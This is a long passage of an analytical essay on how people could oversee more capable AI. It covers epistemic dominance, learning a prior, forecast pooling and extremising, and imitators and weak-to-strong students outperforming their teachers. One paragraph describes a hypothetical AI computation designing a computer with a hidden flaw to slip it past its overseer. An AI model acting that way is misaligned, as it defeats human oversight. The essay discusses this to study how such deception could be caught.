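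Reflection may still be a useful standard even if its result depends on the path taken. If every reasonable path ended with a forecast between 15% and 30%, reflection would rule out 5% and 50%, though it could not choose between 20% and 25%. Some paths, such as those that involve exhaustion or flattery, can also be excluded from the start. But somebody has to decide beforehand which paths are reasonable, and that decision may determine much of the outcome. Nobody can carry out the full process either, so developers can at best approximate it with stand-ins such as HCH, an idealised person who can put questions to copies of themselves.

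### Epistemic dominance

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. His reason is practical. To oversee a powerful computation, perhaps with machines helping them, people need to know at least as much as it does.

He first considers requiring the better-informed beliefs to be more accurate about every quantity. Nobody could meet this requirement, since even true information makes some estimates worse. In the earlier coin example, a forecaster who sees the first toss land heads raises the chance of two heads from 25% to 50%. If the second toss lands tails, the new estimate is less accurate than the old one. He also considers comparing what two reasoners know, but says he has no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief. That leaves him with a definition that depends on who is making the comparison.

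Let 𝔼 stand for your own beliefs, so that 𝔼[X] is your estimate of a quantity X. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it doesn't, your estimate is just the event's probability. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be two other sets of beliefs, whose contents you may not know. From your viewpoint, 𝔼¹ epistemically dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ. Here Φ is something you might find out about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is your estimate of X once you have found it out. The right side is your estimate, given the same discovery, of what 𝔼¹ estimates for X. So whatever you discover about the two, you keep trusting 𝔼¹. If you learn that 𝔼¹ gives an event about 30% and 𝔼² gives it about 60%, your own forecast is about 30%.

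Dominance requires more than a better expected score. The expert whose signal is right 80% of the time is a better forecaster than a novice with a separate signal that is right 60% of the time. But if the expert says 80% and the novice says 40%, the best forecast is about 73%, because the novice's signal still carries information. The expert therefore does not dominate the novice. An expert with both signals would dominate the novice, even though the extra signal lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.156. Christiano wants this stricter condition because an overseer needs all the useful information the other computation has, and an overseer with a better average score could still lack something important.

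Φ must be a "nice" property, which roughly means a simple fact about finitely many of the estimates, known to limited precision. Without a limit like this, the definition leads to paradoxes when X depends on the contents of one of the two sets of beliefs. Christiano is not sure that he has found exactly the right condition.

### From dominance to universality

To apply dominance to computations, Christiano must attribute beliefs to them. For a question-answering system A, he treats its answers as its beliefs. A chess program C answers no questions, but we could assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the value of a pawn. If another program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we could conclude that it knows the number is prime. Christiano does not choose between such methods. For A to epistemically dominate C, A's answers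 must dominate C's beliefs under every reasonable method of assigning them.

He admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. The word is meant to exclude methods of assigning beliefs that do the difficult reasoning themselves.

No single system could dominate every computation, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the system A become more powerful as the computation C does, and writes A[C] for the version compared with C. The family of systems is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. He hopes A[C] need only be slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal computer can run any program with a modest slowdown.

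If you had no reason to trust C, almost anything would dominate it from your viewpoint. But Christiano argues that you can have reason to trust C without understanding its methods. Suppose a program searches through simple rules until it finds one that labels pictures well. You may not understand the rule, but you will trust it because of its record. A[C] must then account for whatever the rule implies about a new picture. A later section covers computations for which this may be impossible.

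A reader's post, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, raises a problem with another wording, under which a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could assign to it. An automatic streetlight seems to meet this definition, though nobody would use one to oversee anything. When it is on, it "believes" that it is dark outside, and it has no other beliefs. The reader's best guess is that this wording describes a computation that would be easy to dominate, rather than one that dominates others. That seems right, and only the comparison between A[C] and C bears on whether one set of beliefs is better than another.

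### Why the standard depends on a viewpoint

Under Christiano's definition, 𝔼¹ must know everything you know. If you are certain of some fact and 𝔼¹ is not, you won't trust 𝔼¹ about that fact, and the equation fails. Christiano points out that "a debate arbitrated by Alice" cannot be universal from his perspective unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does.

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out that 𝔼¹ would have to know even a random number you had just thought of. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once you know 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, learning anything else about 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² would not change your own estimate.

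A reply in the same discussion shows that this does not remove the problem. Suppose 𝔼¹ knows the amount in each of two envelopes, say 0 and 10, but doesn't know which one you will receive. You know which one, but not the amounts. Let X be the amount you will receive. 𝔼¹'s best estimate of X is 5. If you learn what 𝔼¹ believes about each envelope separately, you will know whether X is 0 or 10. This extra information changes your estimate, so 𝔼¹ fails the new test for the same reason as before.

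The philosophers' conditions also exclude experts who lack something you know. If you are certain that a claim is false and an expert gives it a 5% chance, Dorst and his co-authors' condition requires you to raise your estimate to at least 5% on learning that the expert's is at least that high. You won't do so, because you are already certain, and the expert therefore fails the condition.

In other respects Christiano's equation is stricter than their condition. Technicalities aside, it implies theirs, because if you learn only that 𝔼¹[X] is at least t, the equation makes your own estimate at least t. It also requires a rival's opinions to add nothing, as the novice's did, while their condition involves only you and the expert. Taken literally, it also excludes modest experts, as the reflection principle does. Let X be 1 if Φ is true and 0 otherwise. Once you learn Φ, you are certain that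 X is 1, so 𝔼¹ must have been certain of Φ too, even though Φ may describe the opinions of 𝔼¹ itself. Christiano acknowledges that the definition becomes tricky in such cases. A condition that uses inequalities, like the one from 2021, might suit his purpose better.

Christiano would prefer a definition that did not depend on a viewpoint. He thinks it would probably need an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long sought without getting far enough for his purposes. He settles for the subjective version because he thinks it can still address people's worries about advanced AI. Suppose that C designs a computer with a hidden flaw, hoping that A[C] will approve it. If A[C] dominates C from our viewpoint, we expect A[C] to know about any flaw that C knows about, so we do not expect the trick to work. We could still be wrong, but people worry because they have reasons to expect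 something bad, and a method that removed those reasons would address their worry.

This is a sensible position on safety, but it leaves part of the question about priors unanswered. In the comments, Christiano grants that C will sometimes succeed by being "epistemically lucky", when it makes an assumption that A regards as silly and that turns out to be right. A machine that trusted hypothesis C would be in this position if the trend broke. Its success would be luck from the human viewpoint, but someone who shared the machine's prior would call it good judgement. Epistemic dominance cannot settle the dispute because it always takes one side's viewpoint as given.

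### Whether people could adopt the better prior

A commenter on Barnes's account of imitative generalisation wrote that people are very bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are before seeing evidence, and that this is the main reason we need science. The background text Z would also combine a great many large claims, and the commenter could not see, even in theory, how to assign a prior to all of them together, since any part might interact with any other.

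Barnes agreed that people are not especially good at assigning priors, but replied that nothing is better than the best prior of an amplified human, meaning a person with extensive machine help. If amplified humans thought the neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. In theory, the scheme should therefore do better than relying on the network's prior, and should use the best prior available. She said that science collects data and measures how well theories fit them, which affects the likelihood but not the prior. Endless theories fit any set of data, and scientists still choose among them by preferring simple, elegant ones.

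Barnes is right that science needs a prior, but her reply covers only part of the objection. Data can correct a poor prior, as the earlier example of the two texts showed, but not where two hypotheses differ only on D*. Science also helps there indirectly, because what people have learned in other fields affects what they find plausible in a new one. The human prior about a domain therefore already contains a good deal of science.

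Barnes's answer on combining many claims was that people need only compare versions of Z, again with machine help. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, she describes how two models might debate the probability of a hypothesis while a person supervises. One model might argue, for example, that a passage is unreasonable and should therefore lower the prior. She was not sure how serious the obstacle was. *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that it may be a major one, since a person can deal with only a small part of a very large Z at a time. A later section discusses this.

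The adoption argument depends most on amplified humans being able to tell when the network's prior is better. Any fixed alternative will look worse by their own prior, so they would adopt the network's only if they had reason to think it was accurate, such as its record in other fields or an argument they could check. Christiano suggests, for a similar case, that if we trust one reasoner, and it has good grounds for trusting a second reasoner that it designed, then we can trust the second as well. An amplified human might therefore come to trust a prior that no unaided person could evaluate. But if nobody can recognise beforehand that the network's prior is better, the option to adopt it makes no difference. Barnes's claim that the amplified humans' prior is the best we can use is then true in the sense that we would have no grounds for using another.

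Some of what a network has learned is also difficult to defend in an argument. Barnes told AXRP that a model may have found, over many physics problems, that thinking about energy works better than thinking about forces. It may have no argument for this except experience, and no memory of the individual problems. Imitative generalisation is meant to help by recording such lessons in Z, so that people can check the model's preference against the data if it came from data. A preference that came from the network's prior has no such experience behind it, and amplified humans would have to find it plausible for other reasons.

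The argument also assumes that people could adopt the network's prior in a usable form. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, a network's prior exists only in its inductive biases, the features of its design and training that make it learn some patterns more easily than others. Nobody can read it off and compare it with their own beliefs hypothesis by hypothesis. The direct way to adopt it is to train the network on D and let it answer D*, which is the method Christiano and Barnes were trying to avoid. In the dog example, people would regain whatever the network does well along with the snow rule, and they could not keep only the good part without first knowing which part that was.

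## Combining the judgements of many people

A group can forecast better than its members without anyone adopting a better prior, often just by averaging their forecasts. This works partly because of an algebraic result that holds whatever the members believe and however they reached their views.

### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose several people guess a quantity whose true value is t. Call one person's guess x and the average of all the guesses m. That person's error, x − t, equals (x − m) + (m − t), so its square is

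(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Now average each term over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because the guesses above m and the guesses below it cancel out exactly. Rearranging what remains gives

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from m. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, base a method of combining neural networks on this identity, but it applies equally to people. The table works it out for two groups when the truth is 100.

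| Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 110, 120, 130 | 120 | 467 | 67 | 400 |

Suppose the true value is 100. If people guess 80, 110 and 125, the average misses by 5, which is closer than any of the individual guesses. If they guess 110, 120 and 130, the average misses by 20, and the guess of 110 is closer. The identity guarantees only that the average will do at least as well as a typical member. The average does far better than that when people err on both sides of the truth, but only a little better when they all err in the same direction.

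Anyone can calculate the spread before the answer is known, because it does not depend on the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the spread, since the group's squared error cannot be negative. If the members disagree widely, some of them must therefore be badly wrong, but close agreement does not show that they are accurate. In the table, the group that agrees more closely is further from the truth.

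The Brier score is also a squared error, so the identity applies to probabilities, with the truth counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Since probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, everyone errs in the same direction on a single question, and the average can't beat the best member. It can do so only over several questions, and only when different people do best on different ones. Suppose two events both happen. One person gave them 90% and 50%, another gave them 50% and 90%, and each has an average Brier score of 0.13. Their average forecast was 70% both times, which scores 0.09 and beats them both.

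### How much error survives when people err together

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ is positive, we can think of each person's error as the sum of a shared part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a private part. Averaging shrinks only the private part. If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred people's forecasts leaves 1% of one person's error variance. If ρ is 0.3, it leaves 30.7%, and averaging a million would still leave 30%.

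Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Here the hundred forecasters are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and no crowd with the same correlation could be worth more than three and a third. Finding people who think differently would be better than enlarging the crowd. Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 leave 28% of the variance, slightly less than the hundred do.

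The formula covers only errors that average out to zero over many questions. If everyone's forecasts are also too high by the same amount b, the expected squared error is larger by b², no matter how many people are in the group.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a related result about votes. Suppose a group settles a yes/no question by majority, and each member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of whether the others are right. Then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

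Independence here means that learning whether one member was right does not change the probability that another was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not ensure this, because voters who never speak to each other may still have read the same witness reports, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot room. These common causes usually make their errors positively correlated.

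We could instead require only that members' judgements be independent given the shared evidence and other common causes. That is more plausible, but the theorem then requires every member to be more likely right than wrong whatever the shared evidence is, and misleading evidence can make members more likely to be wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes a later version of the theorem that allows for misleading evidence. It requires only that favourable circumstances be at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

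Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions, and each person gets 70% of those right. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each person gets only 30% right. A single person is then right on 62% of all questions, and the majority of a very large group is right on 80%. But the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions, so a randomly chosen person would do better on those.

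A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Weighting the votes by each person's record would solve this, though here the expert's vote would outweigh the other two combined, so the expert would decide alone.

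### When a group should be surer than any of its members

Voting also discards information about how sure people are. Suppose three people start from an even prior, see different pieces of evidence, and each give an event a 70% chance. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so each piece of evidence raised the odds from 1 to 7/3. If the pieces are independent given whether the event happens, someone who had all three would reach odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which is a probability of about 93%.

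If all three people had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be correct. They report the same numbers in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how confident the group should be.

Many cases lie in between. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen it land heads once, and both give tomorrow's toss a two-thirds chance of heads. Two-thirds is right if they saw the same toss, but the right answer is three-quarters if they saw different tosses. Multiplying their odds would give four-fifths, which is too high because both tosses are evidence about the same unknown bias, so the information they provide partly overlaps.

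### Linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and extremising

The simplest way to combine probabilities is linear pooling, which takes their average, weighted or unweighted. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, linear pooling gives 74.5% and logarithmic pooling gives about 91%, because the two forecasts are far apart on the scale of odds. Logarithmic pooling therefore responds more to people who have strong evidence, but also to people who are merely overconfident. It also gives a probability of zero if any single forecast is zero.

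The identity above links linear pooling to the Brier score. *Combining Predictors* describes a matching identity for logarithmic pooling, with error measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A logarithmic pool's logarithmic score is therefore never worse than the average score of its members.

Neither method can produce a forecast outside the range of its members' forecasts, so both turn three forecasts of 70% into 70%. Extremising is a further step that moves the pooled probability p towards 0 or 1. A common formula is

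pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. Setting a to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 3 turns 70% into the 93% that three independent pieces of evidence would justify. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls logarithmic pooling followed by extremising a state-of-the-art method.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why simple averages of forecasts tend to be too cautious. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, random error can push a person's forecast at most one point too high but many points too low, so the average ends up closer to 50%. The median, or middle forecast, avoids this problem.

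Their other reason applies to the median too. Forecasters know that they are missing some of the relevant information, so they sensibly hold back and say 60% or 70% when their own evidence points to something stronger. But different people are missing different things, so the group as a whole is missing less than any one of them. The group's forecast can therefore need correcting even if everyone in it forecast well.

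### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known test of these ideas is the US intelligence tournament introduced in the opening section. Five university groups competed to forecast political and economic events, and the Good Judgment Project, run largely from the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the 199 questions from the tournament's first two years, September 2011 to April 2013.

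The project began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. It randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of others' forecasts, to discuss questions in teams of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Some also took a 45-minute course in probability or in imagining scenarios. In the second year, the project put the 60 best performers, the superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

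The table gives second-year Brier scores by when people made their forecasts. These scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those used so far. Always saying 50% on yes/no questions would score 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
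| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

People chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages are only roughly comparable. But the benefits of teams, training and the elite groups remained when the researchers standardised the scores within each question.

Superforecasters worked much harder than anyone else, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the regular teams. Some of their advantage must come from keeping up with the news, but they were already well ahead in the first week, when they had had little time to revise their forecasts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate for two years running, which would be very unlikely if luck had put them at the top. *The Psychology of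 Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also finds that skill was consistent over time, and that it was greater in people with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

The success of the teams is consistent with the formula for correlated errors. People who discuss a question will probably make more similar mistakes, which reduces the spread and makes averaging less useful. But discussion can reduce the members' own errors by more than it reduces the spread, and by the error identity the team's average then becomes more accurate. The table shows only that individuals forecast better in teams, not whether the average of a team beats the average of equally many people working alone.

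*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best algorithms for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. They did 40% better than the other university groups and 60% better than the simple average of a control group whose members were untrained and worked alone. A simple average does at least as well as the typical forecaster in it, so the algorithms' lead over a typical untrained individual must have been at least 60%.

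Tetlock and colleagues attribute an advantage of roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets. Extremising added a further 35% over unweighted averaging. By this account, a formula applied after the forecasts were made helped more than any single effort to improve the forecasters. The winning algorithm also gave some people more weight than others and discounted old forecasts, so a simpler method may not gain as much.

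Baron and colleagues show the effect of extremising in more detail, using 80 yes/no questions from the first year. For each question they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise, then found the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasts combined | Best value of a | Brier score before extremising | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
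| More expert half, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert half needed more extremising, as we would expect if each member had a smaller share of the available information. More surprisingly, their extremised mean was more accurate than the experts', although their simple mean had been less accurate. Baron and colleagues fitted each value of a to the same questions they used to score it, so the gains are somewhat overstated, but leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the best values.

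### How far to extremise, and away from what

In later work, the right amount of extremising depends on the group. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models forecasters who each hold part of the available information, with varying overlap. It notes that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremising. That makes sense if the members know a great deal and have already shared most of it with each other.

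Extremising can also be a mistake. Baron and colleagues found some cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because people had been overconfident, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when a pooled forecast should be made less extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on a discussion forum, raises the objection that having to choose a gives analysts more room to fit past results. This is a reasonable worry, especially if the new questions differ in kind from the old. A value of a that suited forecasts of elections in 2012 may not suit forecasts about a new technology, where everybody may be relying on the same few articles.

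The formula above moves forecasts away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) points out that moving them away from the prior is more precise. Suppose three people with independent evidence each give an event a 35% chance. If they started from 50%, all three found evidence against the event, and their combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 14%. If they started from 21%, all three found evidence for it, and their combined evidence justifies about 69%. Anyone combining the forecasts therefore has to know or guess the prior to move them in the right direction.

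### Errors that everyone shares

In September 2011 the tournament's organisers asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and gradually lowered their forecasts. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score. A steady forecast of 15% would have scored roughly the same. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, with 1.31.

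This does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But it shows that pooling can do little when everyone leans the same way. An average of forecasts near 15% is still near 15%, and extremising it with a = 2.5 would have lowered it to about 1%.

A bad prior that everyone shares has the same effect on every question it is applied to. In the earlier example, three people each moved from 50% to 70% on independent evidence, and combining their evidence perfectly gives 93%. If 20% would have been a better starting point, the same evidence supports only 76%. Pooling the forecasts combines the evidence but doesn't correct the prior, so their odds are four times too high both before and after pooling.

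Hypotheses A and C show how little averaging can help. If C is true, people who trust A will on average score 0.09 worse than someone who trusts C, on the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1. If their forecasts also vary around A's 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, that variation worsens a typical person's score by another 0.0025. Averaging a large crowd's forecasts can remove only this second loss.

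Satopää and colleagues found that the more elaborate statistical methods of combining forecasts do reduce shared bias. Such methods can use past outcomes to detect a bias, such as a tendency to overestimate how often governments fall, and adjust new forecasts to correct for it. This correction comes from the outcomes rather than the number of people, and it works only for biases that have already shown up in the data.

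The same limits apply to a group of language models, and to a single model that implicitly pools many people's judgements by learning from their writing. In either case, the combined forecast may be better than any contributor's because it contains less noise and draws on more evidence, even though the prior is no better.

A few people in the crowd may have the better prior. If 5 in 100 trust C and forecast 50%, the average rises only from 20% to 21.5%. Giving them more weight would help, but their record on D gives no reason to do so.

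## Why an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and the model f in Christiano's scheme learns by predicting people's forecasts. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives several reasons to think that such models can outperform the people they imitate, even though a model that predicted perfectly what people would say would also repeat their mistakes.

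A model doesn't have to answer by drawing at random from its own predictions, but if it does, the argument for a ceiling holds. Suppose ten chess players of different strengths each contribute equally to the training data. A perfect imitator then plays each move like one of the ten, chosen at random. The average quality of its moves is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for any task in which every person contributes equally to every kind of case.

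### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose that in some position players choose the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies and chooses moves at random in those proportions will be right 40% of the time, but if it always chooses the most likely move, it will be right every time.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the most likely answer. The table shows how often the model is right in this position and in another where 40% of players again find the right move but the other 60% all make the same mistake.

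| Temperature | Mistakes spread over three moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a vote in which the answer with the most support wins, even without a majority. If nine people in ten guess at random among four answers and the tenth knows the right one, the right answer gets 32.5% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 22.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat even a single expert it imitates if the expert's mistakes are random, because the vote is then among that expert's own answers.

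For a yes/no event, the temperature formula is the same as the extremising formula in the previous section, with a = 1/T. A temperature of 0.4 turns a forecast of 70% into 89%. A temperature near zero would turn it into almost 100%. That is fine for choosing a chess move, but it would eventually ruin a forecaster's logarithmic score.

Forecasters can reduce noise by averaging their forecasts. A model that learns to predict people's forecasts, with squared error as the penalty, ends up close to the average of the forecasts they would give. Like other averages, the model's forecasts would therefore probably be somewhat better than those of the people it learned from, even if nobody intended this.

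### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a database of about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training text contained only the moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. Each model's rating is estimated from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, but the uncertainty is much smaller than 500 points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

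Lowering the temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and very little in most. On average, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%. The proposed explanation is that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the majority outvotes each blunder.

One proposed explanation for the third model's failure is that its training data was less varied. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of move than players rated up to 1300, who varied less than players rated up to 1000. Random slips may explain much of the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. This account seems plausible and would explain why two models with different rating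 caps ended up at about the same level, but it was proposed after the fact and is based on only three training sets.

Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not, and they describe the effect as "just denoising of errors".

### Finding the people who know

A vote goes wrong when most people share a mistake, but the right answer may still be somewhere in the training data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways, besides removing noise, that an imitator can outperform its sources. Skill selection is relying on different people for different questions, and skill generalisation is answering questions that none of those people could answer.

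Suppose 10 lawyers in a group of 100 people know the answer to a legal question and the other 90 share a misconception. If everyone writes about it equally often, a model that imitates their writing gives the right answer a probability of only 10%, and lowering the temperature reduces that further. If each lawyer writes about it 20 times as often as each of the others, the probability rises to 69%, and a majority vote over the model's answers will tend to be right. This doesn't require identifying the lawyers, because they wrote most of the text about the question.

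Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They used simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, so that the model could not already know the facts. In the noise experiment, each expert had the right answer to only 20% of the questions, but a model trained on the writing of 100 experts got over 80% right at low temperature. In the selection experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. But the false beliefs in this experiment seem to have been random substitutions, so we can't infer from it how much of the writing on a topic must come from experts to overcome a misconception that most people share.

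People who write a lot about a subject don't always know the most about it. Cunningham mentions conspiracy theories and astrology as subjects where they probably don't. In the earlier example of hypotheses A and C, the few people who trust C would need to write more than the others for a reason connected with being right, but they might write more because they enjoy predicting disasters.

To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required two facts known to different experts. One expert might know which town a composer was born in and another might know the town's mayor, but neither could name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. The model trained on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts, then answered questions that combined facts from different experts. It got 34% right, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most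 common answer of the right type. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60%.

Combining facts that different people hold does more than remove noise, because it can produce an answer that nobody in the group could have given. A machine that had read everything could often do this when forecasting. Its advantage would come from more data and more computation, so people could recognise the improvement once someone showed them the facts it had combined.

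Cunningham's strictest standard for calling a machine superhuman compares it, on each question, with the person who does best on that question. This is harder to meet than a comparison with the best person overall. He argues that a machine would need more than noise reduction and pooled expertise to meet it. The machine might also combine people's knowledge, or use their tacit knowledge, which they apply in making judgements but cannot state.

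People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may have had different aims from the raters. Christiano's scheme also benefits from this gap between judging and producing, because people only have to judge candidate texts, and the search could find a background text that nobody would have thought of writing.

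### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a capable model learns from a single less capable teacher. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise machines much more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones, and trained another copy on correct answers to see how well the larger model could do.

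Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher gets 60%, the student gets 75%, and the same large model would get 90% after training on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only matched its teacher would have recovered none of it.

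The largest models came from the GPT-4 family. The table gives results for three kinds of task, including reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
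| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% with teachers closer to the student | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on unlabelled examples |

Rewarding confidence had the largest effect. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked well on every task.

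A student can beat its teacher because it already has a good grasp of many tasks from its earlier training on text. The teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. In the dog example, a student that already had the concept of a husky might learn from imperfect labels that its task is to identify huskies, and then do so better than the teacher. The improvement comes from the student's prior, which Christiano hesitated to rely on.

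### Random and systematic mistakes

How much a student can improve on its teacher depends on whether it can predict the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher mislabels 5% of examples at random. Nothing in the examples shows which ones the teacher will mislabel, so the best the student can do is learn the true rule and allow for a 5% error rate, and more labels only make the true rule clearer.

Now suppose the teacher makes systematic mistakes, mislabelling every example of a certain kind. The student could learn the true rule or learn to predict the teacher's labels. Predicting the teacher fits every label, while the true rule with a 5% error rate loses an average of 0.2 per label on the logarithmic score. After 100 labels, the data favour imitating the teacher by a factor of about 400 million. The data would eventually outweigh even a good prior that favoured the true rule, whereas in the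 earlier example of two background texts, data corrected people's poor prior.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the labels. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct answers, but finding that moment requires those answers. They note that with unlimited data, ordinary training should lead to perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors, which suggests that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to predict.

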